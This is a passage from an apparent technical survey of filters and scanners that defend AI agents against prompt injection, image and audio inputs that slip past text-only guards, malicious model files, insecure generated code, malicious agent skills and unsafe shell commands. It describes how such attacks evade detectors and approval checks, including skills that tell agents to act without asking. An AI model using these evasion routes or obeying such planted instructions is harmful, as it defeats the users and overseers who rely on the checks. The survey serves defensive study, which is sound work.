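Some of the visible attacks are also easier to detect in text, and others in screenshots. Text detectors found almost none of the pop-ups, because other text obscured the instructions, whereas GPT-4o flagged three quarters of the screenshots. The best text detectors caught at least 92 per cent of the added form fields that contained explicit instructions, more than any image detector. An agent that receives both text and screenshots could check both, but this would produce more false alarms.

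False alarms add up across a page. A combination of the text detectors flagged 2.5 per cent of harmless comments and issue reports, but the pages they came from had 6.7 such passages on average. Liu and colleagues calculate that the combination would flag about 15.5 per cent of harmless pages if the errors are independent. The detectors also relied heavily on explicit wording. When the researchers rewrote the WASP posts to imply their instructions, PromptArmor's recall fell from 70 to 36 per cent.

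### SnapGuard's fixed rules

A large model may be too slow to check every screenshot an agent takes. In *SnapGuard*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried using fixed rules and ordinary OCR software instead, on the theory that malicious pages differ from normal ones in texture and wording.

The texture rule starts with the gradient at each pixel, which measures how sharply the brightness changes there. If g is the size of the gradient, the score is its variance over the whole image:

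φ = mean(g²) − (mean(g))²

A page full of photographs and small print has both sharp edges and flat areas, so its score is high. The researchers found that malicious pages tend to be smoother. They set the threshold at 4,450, aiming to flag no more than 5 per cent of harmless images with this rule. In their examples, two harmless images scored 17,360 and 16,822, and two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672.

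To read the text in a screenshot, SnapGuard runs OCR twice, once on the original and once on a copy with every pixel brighter than 240 (on a scale from 0 to 255) inverted. If a page has pale grey letters at 235 on a white background at 255, inversion turns the background to 0 and leaves the letters unchanged, so the difference in brightness grows from 20 to 235. This works only if the letters and the background are on opposite sides of the threshold.

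SnapGuard then searches the combined text for phrases that prompt a click, request a password, invite the reader to follow a link, or try to override the user's instructions. Finally, it combines the texture and text results into one risk estimate and blocks a suspicious screenshot before the agent acts on it.

Du and colleagues tested the tool on eight sets of attack images based on the same six attacks, and gave each set equal weight.

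| Measure | SnapGuard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average recall | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Average false-positive rate | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Seconds per image | 1.81 | 14.50 |

GPT-4o's recall is higher here than in the benchmark's own results mainly because of the equal weighting. Its recall on each attack is similar in both studies.

SnapGuard's higher average comes entirely from the imperceptible changes. It flagged 53 per cent of the WebInject screenshots and 75 per cent of the altered product images, compared with 0 and 4 per cent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o did better on four of the five sets of visible attacks and matched SnapGuard on the fifth. When the altered product images appeared inside full-page screenshots, SnapGuard's recall dropped to 13 per cent, probably because the rest of the page had enough detail to raise the texture score.

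That dependence is a format assumption. A plain login form can be as smooth as a malicious page, and an attacker who controls a page also controls how much detail it has. The experiments found that random noise did SnapGuard little harm, but they did not test an attacker who adapted to the texture rule.

False alarms are a more immediate problem. SnapGuard flagged 4 per cent of harmless embedded images but 14 per cent of harmless screenshots, the kind of input it would get from a screenshot-based agent. If the errors were independent, an agent that took ten harmless screenshots would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. But screenshots from one site tend to look alike, so the alarms would probably cluster on certain sites, which an agent might be unable to use at all.

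The researchers also removed parts of the tool to see what each contributed. Without the texture rule, recall fell from 0.66 to 0.49, and without the inverted copy it fell to 0.57. Replacing the phrase patterns with the small language model Llama-3-8B lowered recall to 0.37 and doubled the false-positive rate to 0.18. Fixed patterns can thus do better than a language model on short, garbled OCR text, at least when the model is a small one from 2024.

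Preparing the image and running OCR took almost all of SnapGuard's 1.81 seconds. The texture rule took 0.021 seconds and the phrase search 0.001. A developer who already runs an OCR filter could therefore add the texture rule with almost no extra delay, but it would cause more false alarms.

Du and colleagues also tested the standard pipeline with learned detectors in place of word lists. They extracted the text from each image with DeepSeek-OCR and gave it to five text detectors. PromptArmor did best, with an average recall of 0.29, and none of the other four exceeded 0.07. The extraction alone took 79 seconds per image.

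### Text-only filters in front of models that see

A developer may also add image input to a product without changing its text filter. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a filter, or guard, still contributes. They sent 100 harmful requests as text, then sent the same words as plain, readable images with a short instruction to answer the question shown.

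All three guards in the test were learned detectors. WildGuard blocked all 100 requests as text and none as images, and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 as text and none as images. Neither accepts images, so in the image tests each checked only the short text instruction. GuardReasoner-VL, which accepts both text and images, blocked 99 of the 100 in each form.

A safety test might not reveal the difference between GuardReasoner-VL and a text-only guard, because the model behind the guard can also refuse. With InternVL3 as that model, the system refused 100 of the image requests with GuardReasoner-VL and 91 with a text-only guard. GuardReasoner-VL produced 99 of the 100 refusals, while the text-only guard produced none of the 91. With Pixtral, which refuses less often, 60 per cent of the image requests succeeded without any guard. The rate was 59 and 61 per cent with the text-only guards and 2 per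 cent with GuardReasoner-VL.

Zhang and colleagues could tell the guard's refusals from the model's because a guard that blocks a request returns a fixed message and the model never answers. They counted exact copies of that message as the guard's refusals and used another model to identify refusals among the remaining responses.

The same count shows how a test's design can make a guard look more effective than it is. When the researchers disguised harmful requests as code or formal logic and sent them as text, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the guard accounted for 41 to 45 per cent of the refusals. When the test gave WildGuard the original requests instead, it blocked 98 of every 100 and accounted for 99 per cent of the refusals. A guard in a working product would never see the original request, but the researchers found that publicly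 released test software can supply it without the evaluator noticing.

The count needs only saved responses, so a developer can repeat it whenever a product starts to accept a new format. Including harmless inputs also helps. The two text-only guards blocked none of 300 image requests, whether harmful, harmless but suspicious-looking, or ordinary. When the same kinds of request were in text, both guards blocked far more of the harmful ones than the harmless ones, so they could distinguish between the two but had never received the images.

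## Transcript filters for speech and sound

Developers can check a recording much as they check a scanned page, by converting it to text and running their existing filters on the result. The recording starts as a waveform, a long series of numbers that track the air pressure at a microphone. Speech recognition software turns the waveform into a transcript, and the conversation continues if the text filter finds nothing in it. The filter can be a set of keyword patterns or a learned detector.

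Some voice assistants give the transcript to an ordinary language model and read its answer aloud, so the filter and the model work from the same text. Other models process sound directly, so the filter checks the transcript, F(x), while the model receives the recording, M(x). A transcript filter for such a model assumes that any danger in the recording is in the words and that the speech recogniser has transcribed them correctly.

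### What a transcript leaves out

A plain transcript doesn't show who is speaking, or whether the voice belongs to a child, an adult or a synthetic copy of a celebrity. It also loses tone, so a sarcastic "great idea" looks like approval. Speech recognisers usually skip other sounds, such as breaking glass. When two people talk at once, the software may write down only one of them or merge both into a single sentence. Some programs label speakers or note laughter, but they mark only the cues their developers planned for.

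Suppose a landlord uses a voice assistant to take repair calls. A tenant says that the kitchen light flickers, but that it isn't urgent and next week is fine. A smoke alarm is sounding throughout the call. A person listening would ask about the alarm, but the transcript contains only the tenant's words, so the filter has nothing to match and the assistant books an electrician for next week. Even a speech recogniser that got every word right would produce the same transcript, because the alarm isn't speech.

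Leaving out sound can also cause false alarms. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of whether audio models refuse too many requests, pairs speech that seems harmful on its own with background sound that makes it harmless. For example, someone might shout a threat while playing a video game. A filter that reads only the words can't distinguish this from a real threat.

A model that is given the sound may not use it. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) presents an audit of audio models that judge spoken replies, designed to expose where they fail to consider the voice as well as the words. The audit mainly uses synthesised speech, which helps isolate the effect of the voice but makes the results less certain for ordinary recordings.

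### Misheard words

The usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

A speech recogniser's average accuracy gives every word the same weight, but a filter may depend on just a few. Suppose a pattern needs four particular words and the recogniser gets each word right 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all four right in about 81 per cent of cases (0.95⁴). At 80 per cent accuracy per word, that falls to about 41 per cent. Real errors tend to cluster on names, rare words and noisy passages, so the recogniser may get the words a filter needs wrong more often than its average accuracy suggests.

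Unicode normalisation can't repair these errors. If the recogniser outputs "gift guard" instead of "gift card", every letter is ordinary and both words are correctly spelled. A developer could add "gift guard" to the list, but that would catch only one mishearing.

Filters can also miss spoken numbers, because a pattern for card numbers matches digits and a transcript may contain "double four" or "oh". Converting spoken numbers into digits before matching fixes this, as long as the recogniser transcribed them correctly. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI says that its latest voice model recognises letters and digits more reliably. That would help a transcript filter only if the filter's own recogniser had improved too.

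### AudioGuard's two detectors

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) keeps the transcript filter and adds a separate detector for the sound. The two can run in parallel.

The sound detector, SoundGuard, works on the waveform. It adds a small classifier to an existing speaker-recognition network, and the classifier gives each cue a score between 0 and 1. The cues include a child's voice, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, and sounds such as gunfire, crashes, forced entry and human distress.

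The other detector, ContentGuard, transcribes the recording with OpenAI's Whisper and passes the transcript to TextGuard. TextGuard is a small language model that the researchers trained to sort text into one safe category and 15 unsafe ones, such as fraud, harassment and misinformation.

Fixed rules then combine the scores. A rule that uses one cue from each detector has this form:

the rule applies if s ≥ τₛ and c ≥ τ꜀

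Here s is the sound score, c is the content score, and the two τ values are thresholds. For example, a rule might block clips of a public figure's voice giving unauthorised medical advice. If both thresholds are 0.5, a clip that scores 0.8 for the voice and 0.7 for the advice triggers the rule. If the recogniser mistranscribes the name of the medicine and the content score drops to 0.4, the rule no longer applies, even though SoundGuard identified the voice correctly.

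Requiring both scores reduces false alarms, because neither a celebrity's voice nor medical advice is enough to trigger the rule alone. But the rule also misses a case if either detector does. If each detector catches 90 per cent of relevant cases and their errors are independent, the rule catches 81 per cent. Developers can change the rules and thresholds without retraining either detector, but accuracy depends on the thresholds they choose. With all thresholds at 0.5, average accuracy on the researchers' own tests was 86.6 per cent. It stayed above 80 per cent at 0.3 and 0.7, but fell to 35.8 per cent at 0.1 and 40.4 per cent at 0.9.

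### Speech, sounds and generated voices

Kang and colleagues based their benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, on the published policies of more than 20 podcast, conferencing, messaging and streaming platforms. It has three parts: speech clips that combine risky voices with risky words, clips of harmful non-speech sounds, and realistic attacks that use generated voices. The third part is named after the voice company ElevenLabs. The benchmark also includes harmless clips that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, such as sirens in films.

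The researchers compared AudioGuard with single audio models prompted to judge each recording. For clips with speech, an answer counted as correct only if it was right about both the sound and the words. The table gives the results in per cent, along with the share of clips on which each system judged the words correctly.

| Clips | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, sound and words | 83.2 | 35.7 | 28.9 |
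| Speech, words only | 93.6 | 93.4 | 84.6 |
| Non-speech | 87.6 | 74.9 | 72.0 |
| ElevenLabs, sound and words | 89.0 | 73.2 | 40.0 |
| ElevenLabs, words only | 95.9 | 90.2 | 87.6 |

On the speech clips, Gemini 3 judged the words almost as well as AudioGuard, so nearly all of its disadvantage came from judging the speaker. The test made that part hard for a general model because it was prompted to answer with a celebrity's name, "Child" or "Unknown Speaker", and the scoring software accepted only exact matches. SoundGuard, by contrast, had been trained on a fixed list of speakers. On four earlier benchmarks, AudioGuard's lead over Gemini 3 shrank to an average of 4 percentage points.

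Some of the figures are also inconsistent. AudioGuard's reported accuracy on the ElevenLabs clips is 89.0 per cent for sound and words combined but 79.0 per cent for sound alone, and a system can't be right about both more often than it is right about the sound. The results are reasonable evidence that a dedicated sound detector helps, but the exact size of the gain is doubtful.

The benchmark also cannot be used to estimate how often transcript filters fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept a harmful clip only if standard transcript moderation had missed it. TextGuard's high accuracy on the transcripts suggests that they contained much of the evidence, and that a better text filter could find it.

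Part of TextGuard's advantage came from its training data. Kang and colleagues turned written examples into synthetic speech and transcribed it, so the training text contained the kinds of mistakes a speech recogniser makes. This raised accuracy on the words from 90.2 to 93.6 per cent for the speech clips and from 93.2 to 95.9 per cent for the ElevenLabs clips, removing more than a third of the errors in each case. The test clips were mostly synthetic speech too, so the gain could be smaller on telephone calls or recordings of real children.

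### Languages, accents and noise

The same researchers translated 1,350 examples into 16 other languages. TextGuard, trained only on English, had an F1 of 0.862 in English, 0.692 in French and 0.562 in Hindi, the lowest of the 17. Training improved the score in every language but helped English most, so the gap between English and Hindi grew from 0.24 to 0.30. The scores don't show how much of the gap comes from the recogniser, the machine translation or the filter.

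Figures for speech recognition alone are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduces a live translation model that accepts more than 70 languages. Notebookcheck reports that one customer, the Indian voice company BolnaAI, measured word error rates 12.5 per cent lower in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu than with its previous approach. That could be a drop from 16 to 14 per cent or from 40 to 35, and a filter would work much better with the first recogniser than with the second.

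Background noise reduced AudioGuard's combined accuracy modestly, from 83.2 to 79.3 per cent, when Kang and colleagues mixed one of ten noise recordings into the speech clips. Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio lost less, but their scores were much lower even without the noise. The study did not break down the results by accent, so a developer whose callers have strong regional accents would need to test whether the recogniser transcribes the filter's key words correctly in recordings of those callers.

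### Checks in deployed voice systems

A voice assistant's replies can also be risky for reasons that don't appear in their wording. Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, argues that people used to recognize immediately from a robotic voice that they weren't talking to a person. Croucher's example is Dessa, a voice model from the payments company Block that laughs mid-sentence and murmurs along while the other person talks. Such a voice could help a scammer even if every sentence in the transcript looked harmless.

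OpenAI's documents describe several checks on its voice products, including some that use the audio itself. The *Deployment safety* page lists a system card (a report on a model's risks and safeguards) for GPT-Live-1.1, which has powered voice conversations for paying ChatGPT users since October 2026. In July, an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced that supported audio from the GPT-Live models now contains a watermark, a signal that software can detect. The watermark can show that a recording came from OpenAI, but its absence doesn't show that a person was speaking, since the voice could come from another company's model.

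OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) covers the first models in the series, which can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI checks both sides of the conversation as it unfolds, and the system can interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources or end the call. OpenAI does not specify whether these checks use transcripts, the sound or both. Timing would be difficult with a transcript, because a filter that waits for a whole sentence may act after the user has heard most of it, while one that acts sooner has fewer words to evaluate.

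The card compares the new models with their predecessors on difficult prompts from real voice conversations. On requests about illicit behaviour, the safety score rose from 0.74 to 0.97 for the main model and from 0.60 to 0.94 for the smaller one. On emotional reliance, the main model's score fell from 0.88 to 0.82, a change that OpenAI did not find statistically significant. Because OpenAI built the test around cases the older models had handled poorly, the comparison favours the new ones.

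The scored categories are all subjects of conversation, such as self-harm and personal data, and none measures dangers in the voice or the background. In a second test, OpenAI wrote the prompts as text and converted them into speech. Kang and colleagues criticise this method because it adds little that a transcript filter would miss. OpenAI's testers did try childlike voices, impersonation and distorted audio. The company reports that the models followed its policies on voice cloning and impersonation by default, but gives no figures for these tests.

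An older safeguard depended on the sound itself. According to ConductAtlas' *GPT-4o System Card*, a machine-generated summary of OpenAI's document, GPT-4o could speak only in approved voices, and a classifier enforced this as the audio streamed out. That check could not work from a transcript because the words are the same in any voice. GPT-4o also refused to identify speakers by voice in about 98 per cent of the cases where OpenAI considered refusal appropriate. If GPT-Audio has similar training, that training could explain part of its low score in the AudioGuard tests, which required it to name celebrities.

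### Reasons to keep the transcript

A transcript is easy to inspect. A reviewer can search a thousand calls for a phrase, read the surrounding conversation and see which words triggered the filter. To check a high audio score for "human distress", someone has to listen to the recording. When a transcript filter gives the wrong result, comparing the transcript with the recording shows whether the speech recogniser transcribed the words incorrectly or the filter misclassified them.

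Transcripts also let developers reuse text filters they have already tested. Pattern rules like Munirathinam's are fast, so most of the added time would come from speech recognition, which a product that displays captions already runs. AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per clip, including both detectors, compared with 3.2 seconds for Gemini 3. However, AudioGuard ran on a local graphics processor and Gemini 3 ran over the internet, so these times are weak evidence of how much computing each one needs.

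A separate recogniser can help even against attacks on the sound itself. AdvWave, one of the four earlier benchmarks, shares two authors with AudioGuard and contains recordings with waveforms altered to manipulate audio models. TextGuard judged the words in every clip correctly, so the alterations evidently left enough of the wording for Whisper to recover. An attacker who also tuned the recording against Whisper might do better.

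Sound detectors have gaps too. SoundGuard can recognise public figures on its list, but a scammer may prefer to copy the voice of a company's finance director, who isn't on it. Recognising a voice also doesn't show whether the recording is genuine.

The right combination depends on the product. Kang and colleagues suggest that a voice-cloning service could use SoundGuard alone to screen for restricted speakers, whereas in voice chat most of the risk is in the words. The landlord's assistant could keep its transcript filter and add a detector for alarms. SoundGuard's published categories don't include smoke alarms, so the developer would have to train that detector separately.

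## Scanners for code, model files and shell commands

The filters described so far look for content that could mislead a model. Developers and their agents also handle files that a computer can run, and a system that checks these files must first identify their type. An email service that bans programs as attachments must distinguish programs from documents, and a scanner for Office files helps only if the system sends it those files.

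### Identifying a file

The sender of a file can give it any extension and declare any type. The first bytes are a more reliable sign of the format, because the program that opens the file often needs them. Every Windows program, for example, starts with the letters MZ. But a text file can start with those letters too, and some formats share the same first bytes. Word documents, Android apps and Java programs are all ZIP archives, so a tool has to look inside to tell them apart. Source code usually has no fixed first bytes.

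The standard command-line tool for identifying file types, `file`, is over fifty years old and relies on signatures written by hand. In *Magika*, Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) show how fragile these signatures can be for code. The tool recognised a line of JavaScript when there were no spaces around the equals sign, but reported it as plain text when there were.

Magika, Google's learned alternative, takes 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file and uses a small neural network to choose the most likely of 113 types. The researchers trained it on 24 million files and tested it on another 1.2 million. The table gives average F1 in per cent, with each rule-based tool scored only on the types it supports.

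| Formats | Best rule-based tool | Magika |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 96 | 100 |
| Text | 70 | 99 |
| All | 88 | 99 |

Magika improves on the rules mostly in text formats. On PowerShell, a scripting language for Windows, the file command scored 1 per cent and Magika scored 99. The rules were already perfect on PDF, JPEG and PNG files, so a product that accepts only documents and photographs would gain little. Magika takes about 6 milliseconds per file in bulk, compared with less than 1 for the file command, but that is fast enough for Gmail. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that Magika sends several million files a day to Office malware scanners that would otherwise not have received them.

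These scores are for ordinary files and don't measure how well Magika resists an attacker. The researchers left out any VirusTotal sample that an antivirus engine had flagged, because malicious files are more likely to be disguised. They warn that someone with the public model could search for small changes that make it misidentify a file. Magika also gives a single answer, although a file can be valid in several formats at once. A newer version covers more than 200 types. *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026) introduces another learned identifier, built only for text.

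Even a correct identification helps only if the program that opens the file treats it as the same type.

### Model files that can run code

People share a trained model as a file of parameters, the numbers that training produced. Many save it with pickle, a Python module for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of those instructions can call functions, so opening a file from a stranger can run code that the stranger put in it.

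Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, uses a scanner called Picklescan to check uploads against a list of dangerous functions. The site puts a warning next to any file that contains one.

The security company ReversingLabs (2025) announced in February 2025 that it had found two malicious models on the site. Neither had a warning, although both contained code that would connect the victim's computer to an outside address. The models were in the format used by PyTorch, a popular machine learning library that normally packs its pickle files into ZIP archives. These two used 7z archives instead, which ReversingLabs considers the likely reason Picklescan missed them. PyTorch's default loading function couldn't open them either, so a victim would have had to unpack them some other way. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a trial of the method than a finished attack.

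The pickle files inside were also damaged, which exposed a second assumption. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before searching it, but Python runs the instructions as it reads them, so it had run the malicious ones before it reached the damage. ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless file that wrote text to the disk. Picklescan warned about the intact version. For the damaged version, it reported an error but no dangerous function, though Python wrote the text before loading failed.

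Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the report and changed Picklescan to find threats in damaged files. A stricter scanner could treat every file it can't read to the end as unsafe, with little downside, since a damaged model is useless.

The list was still incomplete after those changes. Researchers at another company, Checkmarx, had found functions that could run code but were missing from it. In September, Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reported that the company had uploaded a malicious pickle file undetected to a test repository on Hugging Face. The file could replace the model the user wanted with one from the attacker. A list of dangerous functions has to cover everything in every installed library that could lead to running code. A list of permitted functions can be much shorter, because rebuilding a model takes only a few functions. A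 scanner that uses such a list rejects unknown functions by default.

A more thorough fix is to use a file format that can't carry code. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, holds arrays of numbers and a header with the name, type and shape of each array. The loader copies the numbers into memory without running any instructions from the file, so there are no dangerous functions to search for. Pickle remains common because it is convenient and many existing models use it. Some models also need custom code to load, and ReversingLabs recommends keeping that code separate from the saved parameters. Users who download the code still have to decide whether to trust it, but they can read it first.

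### CodeShield's rules for generated code

Models also write code, and some of it is insecure. LlamaFirewall is Meta's open-source set of guardrails, which Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) describe as a final layer of defence for agents. Two of its three main parts use models to look for jailbreaks and for agents that have strayed from their task. The third, CodeShield, uses fixed rules to check generated code.

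Some of the rules are regular expressions and others use the code's syntax. If a rule forbids an outdated function for scrambling passwords, a regular expression finds the function's name anywhere, including in a comment that warns against using it. A syntax rule parses the code first and matches only an actual call, regardless of spacing and line breaks. According to Meta's *CodeShield*, a quick first scan handles about 90 per cent of inputs, usually in under 70 milliseconds. The rest go to a fuller analysis, which takes around 300 milliseconds.

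CodeShield runs on an older tool, the Insecure Code Detector, according to its download page, PyPI's *CodeShield*. In *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) describe its patterns, about 189 in total, for 50 kinds of weakness in C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Rust, Python, Java and PHP. They hand-labelled 50 pieces of model-written code per language and found that the detector had 96 per cent precision and 79 per cent recall. Vaughan (2026) repeats these figures for CodeShield in *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI*.

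The recall is probably overstated. To create the test prompts, Bhatt and colleagues took open-source code in which the detector had already found a weakness and asked models to write something similar. The results were therefore likely to contain weaknesses that the detector had rules for. *STELP* (2026) reports that on a different benchmark, CodeShield blocked 68 per cent of malicious samples and allowed 93 per cent of harmless ones. That paper promotes a competing tool, which did better on both measures.

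Tests of Semgrep, the program that runs many of CodeShield's syntax rules, are even less encouraging, although they used other sets of rules. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), Semgrep flagged 32.4 per cent of the exploitable applications that one DeepSeek model wrote. On another benchmark, 80 to 83 per cent of the programs it flagged from two Qwen models were insecure, but so were 81 to 87 per cent of all the programs, so flagging them at random would have been about as precise.

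*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) compared vulnerable C and C++ code with code in which developers had fixed the vulnerability. Semgrep flagged 46.5 per cent of the vulnerable cases and 47.9 per cent of the fixed ones. Most of its findings came from one rule about a common function for filling memory, which matched 3,837 vulnerable and 3,932 fixed cases. A fix may leave such a function in place and add a check before it. *SPLASH* (2026) notes that rules are good at finding dangerous code, but that a missing check often leaves nothing for them to match.

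**Fragments.** A coding assistant may suggest only a few lines, which a parser can't always process. Bhatt and colleagues built their detector to cope with incomplete code, and a regular expression can run on a single line. But some weaknesses show only in the connection between lines, such as when one line reads a user's input and another passes it to the operating system. A rule that looks for this connection can't match a fragment that contains only one of the lines. *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024) tested conventional analysis on partial code and found a recall of 6.3 per cent for this kind of weakness.

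The detector has no rules for Go or Kotlin, which are not among its eight languages. Rust is one of the eight, but neither of the syntax tools that Bhatt and colleagues name covers it, so the detector has only regular expressions for Rust.

**Unfamiliar libraries.** Many rules identify functions by name. If a company's own library wraps the outdated password function under a new name, code that uses the library will pass. A developer can add a rule for that library, but only after someone notices that the rule is missing.

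In all three cases the scanner fails open, though a product could at least report which code it could not check. Vaughan recommends using CodeShield as a quick first filter and running a full security scan once the complete program is available.

### Rules and language models on agent skills

Agent skills mix prose with code, so a code scanner covers only part of the risk. Skills can also contain hidden comments, but the instructions in many malicious skills are in plain view. In February 2026, researchers found a campaign that had distributed hundreds of malicious skills through ClawHub, a public site for sharing skills.

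*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Two of the scanners can run with rules alone or with a language model added. All tests that involved a language model used Qwen3.6. The table shows the percentage of skills each scanner blocked.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
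| ClawHub-Mod | Rules | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 85.1 | 50.4 |
| skill-scanner | Rules | 36.1 | 12.0 |
| skill-scanner | Rules and model | 95.1 | 17.8 |
| SkillSpector | Rules | 52.0 | 17.3 |
| SkillSpector | Rules and model | 68.7 | 7.0 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Model | 87.5 | 13.6 |
| skill-vetter | Model | 93.0 | 6.3 |

The two combined scanners changed in different ways because they use the model differently. In skill-scanner, the model can add findings but can't remove the rules' findings, so false alarms can only increase. In SkillSpector, the model reviews every finding and discards those it can't confirm. With Qwen3.6, this more than halved the false alarms but also discarded some correct findings.

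Rules did worst on harm expressed in prose. In one collection of such skills, skill-scanner's rules caught 7.5 per cent of the malicious ones and SkillSpector's caught 11.8 per cent. With the model, the figures rose to 96.8 and 64.5 per cent. *SkillVetBench* (2026) found a similar gap in a smaller test of 19 skills containing prompt injections. VirusTotal flagged none of them, ClawScan flagged 3, and the paper's own language-model judge flagged all 19.

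Some of the rules' false alarms came from assumptions about notation. One skill's declaration limited its command-line use to running Python, but skill-scanner reported the access as undeclared because its rule recognized only the tool's name on its own. Other false alarms came from rules that ignored context. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) looked for skills that loosen human oversight, for example by telling the agent to act without asking. A SkillSpector rule for detecting such skills also matched the protective instruction "do not auto-approve".

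In that study, the question put to the model also made a large difference. The best scanner setup had an F1 of 0.36. GPT-5.4, the language model the scanners use, reached 0.65 when the researchers asked it directly about oversight instead of asking whether the skill was malicious.

Yang and colleagues found that scanners based on language models failed differently. In most of their misses, they had detected the harmful behaviour but not blocked the skill. Across the three models tested, skill-vetter missed malicious skills 177 times. In 92 of those cases, it detected the malicious instructions but passed the skill because it contained no code to carry them out, even though an agent can follow written instructions without such code.

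The software around a model can also make assumptions about format. In 66 cases, neither the rules nor the model in skill-scanner reported the harmful part of a skill. In 39 of these, the instructions exceeded the size limit for the prompt, so the model never received them. A hub could hold such skills for review.

Yang and colleagues reduced some of these mistakes by rewriting skill-vetter's instructions to address the errors they had found. With GPT-5.4, false alarms on one set of 150 harmless skills fell from an average of 66 to 9, and misses among 150 malicious ones fell from 11 to 6. But with the new instructions, Qwen3.6's F1 fell from 0.445 to 0.402 on a benchmark the researchers had not used before.

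Results also depend heavily on the test set. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) reports that skill-scanner with GPT-5.4 had 98.3 per cent recall but only 63.2 per cent precision. Together with its accuracy, these figures imply that it flagged about 57 per cent of harmless skills, compared with 16.6 per cent in the study by Yang and colleagues.

Rules are more consistent than models. When Yang and colleagues ran the model-based scanners three times on one collection of real skills, AI-Infra-Guard's verdict changed on 64 per cent of them and SkillSpector's on 57 per cent. An author whose malicious skill was rejected could therefore submit it again and might get a different verdict. Rules are also usually faster. Three of the four rule-based modes took 4 seconds or less per skill and the fourth took 25, while the modes with a model took between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes. The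 most expensive model-based mode cost 55 cents per skill.

### A single parse for shell commands

A coding agent does much of its work through the shell, the program that runs typed commands. Approval rules let commands that look safe run immediately and require the developer's approval for the others. *ParseGap* (Jieyu Li, 2026) tested eight coding agents in November 2026 and found that every checker allowed some commands whose effects broke the policy.

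Li's repair, ShellPlan, parses each command only once:

1. It translates the command into a plan that lists the programs to start, their arguments, the files involved and the order of the steps. It accepts only part of the shell's language and refers everything else to the developer.
2. It checks every part of the plan against lists of permitted programs and permitted ways of using them.
3. It starts the programs in the approved plan directly, without passing the original text to a shell.

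Like the browser method setHTML(), this avoids the need to keep two parsers in agreement.

ShellPlan let through none of the 4,174 test commands with forbidden effects. Li also ran attacks against agents based on ten models. The attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 runs without a guard, 6 with a language model judging each command, and none with ShellPlan. ShellPlan's checks took a median of 1.28 milliseconds per task, while the language model's took about 6 seconds.

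Agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with ShellPlan, compared with 93 without a guard. Nobody was available to approve the commands it referred, so an agent had to find another way or give up. Forty of the tasks were written to call for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't accept, and these account for 15 of the 19 lost completions. Of the 60 standard development tasks, agents completed 49 with ShellPlan and 53 without. Agents based on the six most capable models completed all 36 of their standard tasks either way, often by rewriting a rejected command. Agents based on the four smaller models were much worse at recovering from rejections.

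In recorded sessions from real agents, the share of read-only steps that ShellPlan admitted depended heavily on how the agent wrote its commands. ShellPlan admitted 75 per cent of these steps in one set of sessions. In another it admitted none of 108, because that agent began every command by changing directory, which ShellPlan did not support. This is also a format assumption, but when it fails, the developer gets an unnecessary request for approval and no unchecked command runs.

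Li proves that an approved plan can write only to permitted files and start only permitted programs, apart from a few listed exceptions. The proof assumes that the installed programs behave as specified, and it doesn't cover an approved command that reads confidential files. It also excludes commands that run the project's own code, such as its tests, because a plan can't show what that code will do. Developers who allow those commands still need a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network connections a program can reach.

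## Delimiters, role tags and link filters

A shell command has a grammar, so ShellPlan can determine where each argument ends before anything runs. Developers often write prompts as if prompts had a grammar too. They put a line of symbols before and after an untrusted document, label each message with its sender's role, or store outside text in a named JSON field. Many also repeat the user's request after the document, so that the last instruction the model reads is legitimate. These safeguards are format rules because they work only if the model interprets the marks as the developer intended.

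### Spotlighting

Spotlighting was an early attempt to make the marks more reliable. Microsoft described it in a March 2024 research paper and later added it to its Prompt Shields product. Microsoft (2025) lists three versions. Delimiting puts a randomly chosen marker before and after the untrusted text. Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, so "Meet at noon" becomes "Meet^at^noon". Encoding rewrites the text, for example by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns "Meet at noon" into "Zrrg ng abba". In each version, the developer's instructions explain the marking and tell the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text.

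Delimiters mark only the start and end of a document, so an attacker who can guess the closing delimiter can make the document appear to end early. Choosing the delimiters at random makes them harder to guess. Datamarking and encoding apply to every word, which leaves no single boundary to imitate, but the model has to read through the marks or decode the text, and this may make a weak model worse at its task.

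According to Windows Report's *Microsoft develops Spotlighting to protect AI systems from attacks*, Spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks in 2024 from 20 per cent to below the level tests could detect. Microsoft classes it as a probabilistic defence, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but can't rule them out.

### Where a quoted field ends

Consider a hotel review stored as JSON:

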